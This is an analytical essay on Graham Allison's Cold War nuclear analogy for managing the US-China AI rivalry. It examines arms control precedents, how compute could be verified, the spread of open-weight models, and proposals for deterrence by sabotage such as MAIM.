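# Graham Allison's nuclear analogy for managing AI between great powers

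## Allison's argument and the limits he sets to it

Graham Allison is an American political scientist at Harvard who has spent much of his career studying nuclear weapons, how governments make decisions in a crisis and, more recently, the rivalry between the United States and China. Since 2023 he has argued that the two countries should draw lessons for handling artificial intelligence from how the United States and the Soviet Union handled nuclear weapons in the Cold War. He heavily qualifies this nuclear analogy, because he thinks the two technologies differ at least as much as they resemble each other.

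Allison's first book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), is a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis with more than 500,000 copies in print. According to the biographical note to *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024), his paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a group of former officials and business leaders, he was the founding dean of Harvard's Kennedy School and directed its Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs until 2017. He also advised the Secretary of Defense under Ronald Reagan and served as an Assistant Secretary of Defense under Bill Clinton.

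Allison is best known for Thucydides's Trap, his term for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison (2015), in *The Thucydides Trap*, counted 16 such cases and found that 12 ended in bloodshed. His 2017 book *Destined for War* gives the same count, drawn from the past 500 years, according to ChinaFile's page on *Destined for War* (2017). China's leader, Xi Jinping, raised the Trap with Donald Trump in May 2026, as de Guzman (2026) reported in *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap’*. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, quotes Xi as saying in Washington that September that it can be overcome. The review essay *War with China* compares Allison's book with the work of Thomas Wright, who expects no major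 war because all the great powers want to avoid one.

The method behind the Trap is applied history, which uses past cases, with their similarities and differences, to inform a present decision. In Carnegie Council's *Destined for War* (2017), the host of a talk by Allison explained that his book of the same name took five years of work in the Belfer Center's Applied History Project. In a later Belfer Center paper, Allison describes his assignment as two "Applied History questions": what the past teaches about collisions between great powers, and what the United States should learn from it for its China policy. In his writing on AI, he asks much the same questions about a different period of history.

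Allison draws the nuclear analogy in two texts, one written with Henry Kissinger and one written alone. Neither belongs to the series of papers that the Belfer Center publishes under the name of an Avoiding Great Power War Project. In that series, *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021) compares the United States and China in six technologies, and *The Great Military Rivalry* (Allison and Glick-Unterman, 2021) covers the military side. Both papers carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and imply no endorsement by Harvard or the center. According to Harvard Kennedy School, Allison and his colleagues first wrote their reports on the rivalry as memos for the change of administration after the 2020 election. The AI chapter of *The Great Tech Rivalry* is a scorecard and does not discuss nuclear history. It shows, for instance, that in 2018 Chinese startups took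 five of every ten venture-capital dollars invested in AI and American firms took four. Allison and his colleagues also adopt the judgment of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that China had become a "full-spectrum peer competitor".

### The argument of 2023

Both texts rely on a vocabulary that strategists developed during the Cold War. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm greater than anything the attacker could gain. Between nuclear powers it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an enemy's first attack. When both sides have that ability, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, a situation called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Arms control covers the tacit or written limits that rivals accept on weapons, tests, deployment or spread, and verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.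 Non-proliferation is the effort to stop a dangerous technology from reaching more states or groups. Crisis management covers the practices that keep an incident between armed rivals from becoming a war. All of these are meant to produce strategic stability, in which no rival has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for a decisive advantage.

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Allison and Kissinger, the former secretary of state, start from the 78 years after 1945, which passed without a war between great powers or another use of nuclear weapons. Almost nobody in 1945 expected this. The United States and the Soviet Union were deadly enemies racing to build ever larger arsenals, but they kept finding what the article calls "islands of shared interests". Neither wanted more states to get the bomb. Each also had reason to fear that a rogue actor would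 get hold of one of the other's weapons, so they told each other how they guarded their own.

Some of this cooperation came before MAD. While both governments were still doing all they could to achieve superiority, they agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The timing matters for the analogy because the United States and China are also in a race that neither has given up on winning. If the Cold War rivals had begun to cooperate only once they were deadlocked, their example would be of little use now.

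Kissinger and Allison then turn to a failed plan from 1946, when the United States proposed handing all atomic weapons to an international authority and the Soviet Union refused. They see similar ideas in Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish the technology, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's demand that a global governmental body control it. They argue that all of these would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a competitor might use against it. Britain and France built their own bombs even though they had American protection.

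So the two authors looked for something that rivals could accept while continuing to compete. In 2023, they wrote, only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models. Two governments can reach agreements that twenty could not, but this advantage would disappear if other countries gained the same capacity. They therefore saw a "narrow window" and recommended that Joe Biden and Xi meet that November to talk about AI at length and face to face.

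The article's proposals run from the domestic to the global:

- Every company able to train new AI models should set up a group to study the human and geopolitical consequences of its work.
- The president and Congress should create a national commission of nonpartisan former leaders to propose mandatory safeguards. These should include continuous assessment of the computing capacity needed for training, and tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model.
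- The two presidents should tell each other how they personally judge the risks, what their countries are doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how they keep their companies from exporting dangers.
- A joint advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists, with others who have thought about the subject, should prepare the following round. Its members would have no formal endorsement from their governments, an arrangement that diplomats call Track II.
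- In the longer run, formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI programs should lead to an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

The last of these seems inconsistent with the dismissal of Marcus. The most likely way to reconcile them is that the two bodies would have different powers. The authority of 1946 would have been the only owner of atomic weapons, whereas the atomic energy agency checks on states that keep their own facilities. Kissinger and Allison do not state this distinction, and they give no detail on what an AI agency would inspect.

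### Where he says the analogy breaks

The two authors warn that history is "not a cookbook" and name three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that anyone borrowing from the nuclear era has to address. Each one undermines a different part of the Cold War method.

Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison expect competing companies to give too little weight to national interests when they trade risk against reward. Private ownership also makes diplomacy harder. An American president could promise Moscow to cap the country's missile force because he controlled it, but he does not have that control over a company's model.

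AI is also digital. Nuclear weapons required a large industrial base, which produced physical objects that an adversary could count. Limits emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. The authors argue that the important advances in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories, and that outsiders can hardly observe its deployment. They may overstate the difficulty. They name only two AI superpowers partly because advanced training needs a mass of computing hardware, which is physical.

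The remaining difference is speed, since arms control developed over decades and AI moves too fast for negotiations of that length. Kissinger and Allison want restraints in place before states build AI into their security systems and before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 thought likely within five years. This urgency fits poorly with their own program, in which a national discussion comes before an international one and the agency is left for the longer term.

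The 2023 article calls the differences between AI and nuclear weapons "at least as significant as" the similarities. A year later, in the Aspen paper, Allison calls them "more salient than the similarities", and nearly all of his reasons concern who is in charge. Governments invented nuclear weapons, owned them, employed the people who understood them best and kept the knowledge secret. With AI, private companies own the advanced chips, choose which models to train and which risks to run, and decide how much to tell the public. Allison calls the idea that Washington could nationalize the leading laboratories "sheer fantasy", because Americans no longer trust their government as they did after 1945 and because politicians depend on money from wealthy people and firms. Unless there is a major catastrophe, he expects the government to have no more success in limiting AI over the coming decade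 than it had with social media companies.

That prediction weakens the 2023 program more than Allison acknowledges. The national commission was supposed to produce mandatory safeguards, and the talks with China depend on each leader being able to guarantee the conduct of his country's companies. If the American government cannot bind its own firms, it has less to offer Beijing, even if the two governments share interests. But Allison does not withdraw the proposals, and the Aspen paper still refers readers to the 2023 article as a starting point.

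### Why consult history at all, and why keep racing

Allison thinks one thing the past can offer is perspective, even if the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the likenesses. He writes in the Aspen paper that nobody knows how likely the gravest AI risks are or what to do about them, but that the ablest people of the late 1940s were no less confused about the bomb. Henry Stimson, the hard-headed Secretary of War who had just helped win the Second World War, advised President Truman to share the atomic monopoly with Stalin's Soviet Union and with Britain. Workable ideas took years to appear, and they were often not the ones that eminent people had first proposed. A reader can accept this even if AI has no technical resemblance to a warhead.

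In the other part of his argument, Allison replies to American strategists who call talks with China a fool's errand. He argues that each superpower most wanted to be the only one with nuclear weapons, but otherwise preferred two owners to several, and several to many. The Soviet Union and the United States therefore both gained from keeping the bomb away from others, however much they hated each other. This reasoning shows that hostility alone does not rule out agreement. But the Cold War cannot show whether Washington and Beijing rank the outcomes for AI in the same way, since a government that earns money or influence by spreading its AI abroad may not want to limit the technology to two countries. The 2023 article would need to show that they do to support its larger claim that nuclear lessons are the best guidance available.

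Allison sees no conflict between such talks and the AI race. One of his six conclusions in the Aspen paper is that the United States must remain the leader in AI, and he finds American national security officials virtually unanimous on this. He assumes that Xi has the same ambition for China, and he places AI at the forefront of what he considers the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry in history. He says the two countries are competing for supremacy, "whatever that means". He considers it normal for great powers to seek superiority and negotiate limits at the same time, because the United States and the Soviet Union did both during the same decades.

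Allison has also given a reason to doubt that this will work as well with AI. On November 18, 2024, he discussed *Genesis*, a book by Schmidt, Kissinger and Craig Mundie, with Schmidt at Harvard. According to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), a student associate's summary of the event, Allison warned that a country which led in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across the board, could use it to innovate faster and widen its lead. A rival that feared permanent disadvantage might then attack first. An American lead could therefore undermine strategic stability as well as provide safety. The Aspen paper contains no answer to this problem. At the forum, both men suggested cooperation modeled on Cold War agreements. They said people should keep control of decisions to deploy weapons, and AI that can improve itself should stay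 under strict human governance.

### 80, 80 and 9

Allison's more recent public statements have mostly concerned the wider peace. He sums it up in three numbers, which he asks audiences to match with the right questions. In the Aspen paper, they were 78 years since the last great-power war, 78 years since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war, and 9 states with nuclear weapons today. By September 2025, both counts of years had reached 80. Allison finds the 9 perhaps the most remarkable, because John F. Kennedy had predicted 25 to 30 nuclear states by the 1970s.

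Allison uses the numbers in the Aspen paper as encouragement. Earlier generations faced a technology that could kill millions and came through, so people confronting AI can draw insight and inspiration from them. But he credits the long peace to grace and good fortune as well as to statecraft, which limits how much of it people managing AI can copy. He also doubts that the peace will last another generation.

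He developed the theme of a fragile peace through 2025. In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he credited the long peace to postwar leaders who set out to prevent a third world war. That November he published *The End of the Longest Peace?* (2025) in Foreign Affairs, which opens by observing that this is the longest period without great-power war since the Roman Empire. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 he again presented the numbers, now 80, 80 and 9, as Xu (2026) reported in *Graham Allison Sees ‘Mutual Deterrence’ Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*. The "mutual deterrence" of that title is economic. Trump had imposed tariffs of 145 percent, Xi had tightened China's grip on rare earth supplies, and each found that the other could do him serious harm. On a Davos panel about the two countries, the other four speakers raised AI and Allison did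 not, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Graham Allison at Davos*. His Davos remarks therefore show how he sees the rivalry but add nothing to his case about AI.

He returned to the subject in October 2026 as the moderator of a forum. The Harvard Crimson's report, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), attributed no opinions to him. Both of his guests described a tight race in which the United States was still ahead. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months. Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on technological competition, called the two countries increasingly "neck and neck". Bajraktari also described China's rapid worldwide release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run or alter them. These releases complicate the picture of 2023,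 because two countries can dominate the making of advanced AI without controlling who uses it. Sullivan came close to Allison's position on diplomacy. He did not think China was ready for an agreement on pacing the most advanced systems, but he thought the two governments would need some form of diplomacy to get through this period.

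## Arms control and non-proliferation: can AI be counted, inspected and kept from spreading?

For the diplomacy Sullivan had in mind, the two governments would have to agree on what to limit and how to verify each other's compliance. Allison draws on the record of nuclear arms control for both, and that record began with a failure.

### The plan of 1946

Stimson put his advice to Truman in writing on September 11, 1945, a month after the bombing of Nagasaki. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) recalled that he and Truman had discussed whether it was safe to share the bomb with Russia "while she was still a police state". He still hoped that Russia would change, but he no longer wanted to wait for that. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War*, his deputy, Robert Patterson, summarized the proposal that the United States, after talking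 to Britain, should approach Russia about an agreement to limit the bomb's use in war and encourage peaceful atomic energy.

A committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, produced a far more ambitious plan. Its consultants followed the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in recommending an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of atomic energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they relied less on inspection than on having the authority own whatever a country needed to make a bomb. Kissinger and Allison write that Acheson essentially agreed with Stimson. This overlooks a difference that matters for their own case, because the plan that failed was Acheson's, and their approach is closer to Stimson's, which was to begin with talks among the few key states.

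The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, after adding "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no Security Council member could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, with a convention banning nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterward. Neither government changed its position. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect.

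The Soviet evidence mostly supports Kissinger and Allison's view that plans like the Baruch Plan fail over sovereignty. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses documents from Stalin's files showing that in November 1946 he approved a call for permanent international inspection bodies. But in August 1945 he had launched a crash program to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

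A rival explanation is that the terms were unfair. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. If that was the main reason it failed, a fairer plan for AI might do better. But Gromyko's recollection suggests that no plan would have succeeded, although it is one man's memory of a secretive leader.

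The failure of 1946 is better evidence against Marcus's global AI authority than against the six-month pause that Musk wanted, because a country that pauses hands nothing over and can start again. The harder problem is getting everyone to observe the pause. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has written that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree. A pause is therefore more like the nuclear agreements that rivals did reach, which depended on whether each side could check the other's compliance.

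### The limits that rivals accepted

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test ban, 1963 | All nuclear tests except those underground | Their own instruments, with no on-site inspections |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of weapons to more states | International inspections in states without nuclear weapons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | Missile defenses and growth in missile launchers | Their own intelligence, including satellites |
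| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | A whole class of missiles, which both sides destroyed | On-site inspections |
| START, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Numbers of long-range weapons | On-site inspections and exchanges of data |

The 1963 treaty exempted underground tests because of a dispute about verification. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspectors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and wording, so they banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. Kissinger and Allison cite the ban as an example of a shared interest in avoiding fallout. It did reflect that interest, but it also shows that verification can determine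 which shared interests end up in a treaty.

The 1972 missile-defense treaty fits Allison's view that rivals can compete and negotiate at once. Both governments feared that defenses would make a first strike more tempting, but the United States also had other motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control agreements (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that the Nixon administration pursued a combination of them.

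The nuclear agreements of the 1970s only slowed the growth in launchers. Large reductions began with the treaties of 1987 and 1991, when the Cold War was ending. Kissinger and Allison write that the two superpowers' arsenals held more than 60,000 weapons at their peaks. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, gives about 12,300 for the whole world today, a fall of roughly four-fifths, although the number is rising again as China builds more. For two countries in an AI race, the modest caps of 1972 are a more realistic precedent than the later cuts.

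Much of this structure is gone. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, and New START expired on February 5, 2026 without a replacement. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) add in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, after negotiators had removed every mention of AI from the draft. Anyone proposing AI arms control in 2026 therefore has fewer working institutions to build on than Allison and Kissinger had in 2023. This doesn't refute Allison, since an agreement that lasts thirty years can still have been worth making.

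### Has a great power ever given up a weapon it feared?

Biological weapons are the best test of Kissinger and Allison's claim that no great power has forgone developing such a technology. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them for the United States and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. An international convention banning them followed in 1972.

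Taken literally, the claim still holds, because the United States had developed these weapons before it gave them up. A stronger defense is that it could do without them, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, make the narrower claim that there is no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacks a ready substitute. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise find that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. So great powers mainly give up capabilities they can do without. Advanced AI as a whole is not one of these, although some military uses of it might be.

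The Soviet Union, however, signed the 1972 convention and secretly ran a very large biological weapons program in violation of it. The convention had no inspection system and still lacks an effective one. The case weakens Allison's "never", but it shows the danger of relying on a ban that nobody can check.

Allison wants an agency for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains that under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, and the others agreed not to acquire the weapons, with the IAEA providing safeguards. The nuclear states also promised to negotiate toward disarmament, but with no deadline. Such an agency is consistent with Allison's view of great powers, because the IAEA did not require them to give up their arsenals.

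An AI agency that faithfully copied the IAEA would inspect everyone except the United States and China, whose companies train the most capable models. If Kissinger and Allison want inspectors inside American and Chinese laboratories, they are asking for more authority than the IAEA has ever had over the superpowers' weapons. Most works in Hatz's review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the comparison, including the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the lack of shared alarm about AI comparable to the alarm after Hiroshima.

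### What inspectors could count

A missile is a large object in a known place, and building another takes time. The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored in a file. Someone can copy that file and leave the original intact. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a weapon with advanced software may look the same as one without it, and that a state could update the software after inspectors leave.

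Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem because they could not easily see whether a missile carried a nuclear warhead. Several treaties therefore limited or banned whole classes of missiles, whatever their warheads. The equivalent for AI would be to limit something visible that advanced models depend on, most obviously the thousands of specialized chips that companies use to train them.

Even visible things can be hard to inspect, for a reason that Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out in a formal model. One state may arm in secret, and its rival offers it concessions not to. Suppose first that the rival has only its own spies and satellites. In slightly simplified notation, a deal is possible only if

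δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is what the arming state expects to gain by cheating. λ is the chance that one round of secret effort succeeds, G is the gain if it does, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what the state expects to lose. S is the benefit the deal creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war, and τ is the chance that the rival notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. If λ is 0.1, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the term in brackets from 0.28 to 0.82, which makes punishment about three times as likely.

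Inspections can raise τ. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If they learn too much, their own government may do better by breaking the deal and using what it knows. No agreement is possible when any access that would reveal cheating would also reveal this much. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in almost every superpower negotiation. Most of the agreements covered arms that each side could monitor on its own, and the two governments accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the exposure was mild.

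Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, applies the trade-off to AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Large clusters of chips are fairly easy to find because they use a lot of power and need cooling and networks, and their operators could produce logs of the chips' use. Neither country would have to stop training models, but each would get warning of what the other was training.

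The same computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how this mixing of civilian and military uses affects arms control. A monitor checking a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilize its computers and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. Daley expects a vicious circle in which governments restrict access for fear of spying, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. He thinks technical safeguards could slow this but not end it.

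Counting chips has other limits. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computation needed for a given level of performance on one image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, matching the performance of a training run that just reached the threshold would take only a sixteenth of the computation three years later. Developers can also split a run among several sites, or improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer when it answers. Sastry and colleagues, in a work that Hatz reviews, note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Running a trained model also takes far less hardware than training it.

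Kissinger and Allison's doubts about verification are too pessimistic for training and roughly right for everything after it. Two governments could probably learn a good deal about who was training a very large model, but they would have much more trouble finding out who had a copy.

### Two owners, many copies

The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked as well as it did partly because both superpowers wanted it to. Allison's hope for AI depends on Washington and Beijing both wanting to keep it from spreading, and the evidence on China is mixed at best. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could compete with leading American systems on many tasks. Within weeks Microsoft, Amazon's cloud service and Huawei, among others, were offering it. A country that is behind has reasons to release models openly, since free models win users abroad and cut into the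 profits of the American leaders.

China's diplomacy does not suggest that it wants to keep AI between two powers either. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for governing AI worldwide and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the proposals include technology sharing. They see the organization as a way for Beijing to set the rules and speed the spread of AI to China and its allies. If they are right, China wants international governance, but not the kind that would limit AI to two countries.

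American firms have not managed to stop their models from spreading. Outsiders leaked Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and open versions of GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months. According to Ferguson, Anthropic recently estimated that open-source models, foreign programs and other uncontrolled actors would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. Mythos had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, so both governments might well want to contain this capability. They would have to act before the first open release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

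McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, asks whether the nuclear record offers "transferable lessons or false equivalence" and finds some of each. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force about 25 years after the first bombs, and it helped to stigmatise states that build nuclear weapons outside it. McNamara would like a similar stigma for dangerous uses of AI, but he expects it to come under serious pressure because AI is so much easier to replicate than nuclear weapons. He would reinforce it with licensing and by tracking chips as governments track weapons-grade uranium. He also suggests that one power could make a voluntary concession and press the others to match it, and he thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first. That seems optimistic to me, since the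 EU has few frontier developers whose restraint Washington or Beijing would feel obliged to match.

### Whether to negotiate at all

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control with China altogether. They argue that China would sign an agreement in order to cheat on it, and they cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and the poor Soviet record of compliance. American courts would make American companies comply, they say, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that any general slowdown would help China catch up, because it is behind in the best models and in chips. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent instead.

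The biological weapons case shows that the fear of cheating is reasonable, but not that agreements are useless, because monitoring exists for rivals who do not trust each other. In a later book, Vaynman finds that states that expected deception have sometimes taken a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI is impossible to verify, since computing time, model weights and talent cannot be inspected or capped. But their own policy requires governments to know where the advanced chips are. They describe how badly this works today, citing Singapore prosecutors' charges against three men over servers with restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services. Some of the same tracking could support an agreement if the United States can fix these leaks, but if it cannot, export controls will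 also be hard to enforce.

Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, also starts from China's weakness but reaches the opposite conclusion. He writes that Moscow would not discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States in strategic forces, whereas China needs to talk now because it is behind and has reason to fear American preemption. He wants détente based on AI arms control, with the two powers using their duopoly to stop the spread of models at the level of Mythos. His position is the closest to Allison's in this debate, and he cites Kissinger's recommendation in support of it.

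Ferguson has to explain why the leader would agree. He says that the United States is overstretched and cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race. Daley's analysis suggests that this will persuade Washington only if it doubts that its lead will last. A government that expects a durable monopoly has little reason to warn its rival. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly think the 1968 treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Allison can reply that the test ban came earlier, but it did not require either side to give up an advantage it was counting on.

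Shaw, Herzog and Potter treat AI laboratories, and not only governments, as powerful actors, whose decisions about releasing a model can change the risk from weapons of mass destruction faster than states can write rules. They therefore want "anticipatory arms control", in which laboratories, governments and weapons experts agree on restraint before a dangerous capability spreads. In April 2026 their center brought together more than 100 people from these groups at Pacific Grove, California, and the organizers later published seven principles, including that developers must help govern the risks in advance. The principles are not binding, and the authors concede that many firms and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their job.

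The handling of Mythos shows how much already depends on the companies. Anthropic itself decided to withhold the model from the public and give it to more than 50 large organizations so they could repair their software. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 asks some developers to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary.

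## Deterrence: is there an AI equivalent of mutual assured destruction?

A voluntary review will not restrain a government that expects moving first to give it a decisive advantage. In the Cold War, the main restraint on such a government was fear of retaliation, which did not depend on a treaty or inspectors. If a similar fear restrained AI rivals, the weakness of AI arms control would matter less.

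### Why fifty warheads are enough

Suppose a country has 1,000 nuclear warheads and an enemy destroys 95 percent of them in a surprise attack. The attack has succeeded by any ordinary military measure, but the victim can still fire the 50 surviving warheads at 50 cities. Even an attack that destroyed 99 percent would leave ten warheads.

*The Path to AI Arms Control* cites an American intelligence estimate from 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans, about a third of the population, even after a successful American first strike. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons at the time.

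Governments therefore work hard to ensure that some of their weapons would survive an attack. The United States spread its warheads across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, an arrangement called the triad, so that an enemy who found a way to destroy one kind would still face the other two. It also built backup communications so that an order to retaliate would get through. But Kissinger and Allison stress that deterrence depends on credibility as much as capability, since the enemy must also believe that the victim is willing to fire.

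Missile defense can upset this balance, even though it sounds purely protective. A system that shoots down 90 percent of incoming warheads is nearly useless against all 1,000, because 100 get through. But if the side that owns it strikes first and only 50 enemy warheads survive, just five get through. The defense most helps the side that shoots first, which is why the superpowers agreed to limit such systems in 1972.

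A country that fell behind in AI would need an equivalent of the 50 warheads, something that the leader's progress could not take away and that the leader believed the other country would use.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that the threat of sabotage could serve as an AI equivalent of mutual assured destruction (MAD). It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that alone had superintelligence might dominate all the others, so its rivals would disable its project before it was finished. A government that expected this would have less reason to try. The proposal is not Allison's, although he and Schmidt have worked together on other subjects.

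MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, acknowledges that MAD is built on retaliation and MAIM on preemption, and compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The difference matters because a state whose 50 warheads would survive an attack can wait to use them, while a state that relies on sabotage must act before its rival's project succeeds, and must judge from incomplete evidence when that will be.

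AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's AI progress. It might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that China was racing to build superintelligence, and sabotage a national cloud computing service. Or it might monitor chips and miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, as well as some of the leading American developers. Each government would also know that the other was making the same guesses, so each might attack for fear of being attacked, a kind of instability that secure second-strike forces reduce between nuclear powers.

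Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at the point where large numbers of AI systems conduct AI research without human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is very late, because a state that has automated research may already be close to a decisive advantage. A state could also approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Inspections would help, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to allow them. But the institute considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot detect without inspections.

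Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They add that vague lines can deter, and point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid to find out how Washington would respond. This is a fair point about vagueness, but everybody can see a blackout, unlike a slight increase in the automation of a research program.

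The objection about escalation is harder to answer. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, point out that a state which halts its program loses about as much as a state whose rival sabotages it. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let V be the value of reaching superintelligence first, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C any further harm the saboteur inflicts. If halting is worth zero, racing pays whenever

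(1 − s)V > sC

If the state loses only its project to sabotage, C is zero, and racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If s is 0.9, C must exceed a ninth of V to deter the state, and V here may be world dominance. The saboteur therefore has to threaten much more than the AI project. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and warns that threats against other assets carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. According to its essay, sabotage by both sides slowed AI development but never stopped it in the tabletop exercises the author had seen.

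Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful in itself, and that many of these dangers would exist in any race for superintelligence, even without their scheme. They want governments to agree on steps of escalation and ways to verify each other's work, so that sabotage is less likely to come as a surprise. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. This resembles the 1972 limits on missile defense, because both sides would deliberately stay vulnerable. But it conflicts with non-proliferation, because some of the security that protects a project from a rival government also keeps criminals from stealing its models.

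Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* roughly estimates how likely deterrence is to work if the United States is the leader. It gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give deterrence about a 25 percent chance of working. They are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest a deterrent much less reliable than the 50 warheads.

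### The nuclear arsenals that already exist

A country that lost the AI race would still have its nuclear weapons. In Wilson (2025), *An Interview with Graham Allison on a Trump-Xi Deal*, Allison said that the United States and China live under nuclear mutual assured destruction today. In 2023, he and Kissinger asked whether AI might erode this deterrent and concluded that nobody could yet answer with confidence.

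*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on this question, commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors disagree. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI could end nuclear deterrence only by making possible a first strike that destroys virtually everything or a defense that stops virtually everything, and he expects neither.

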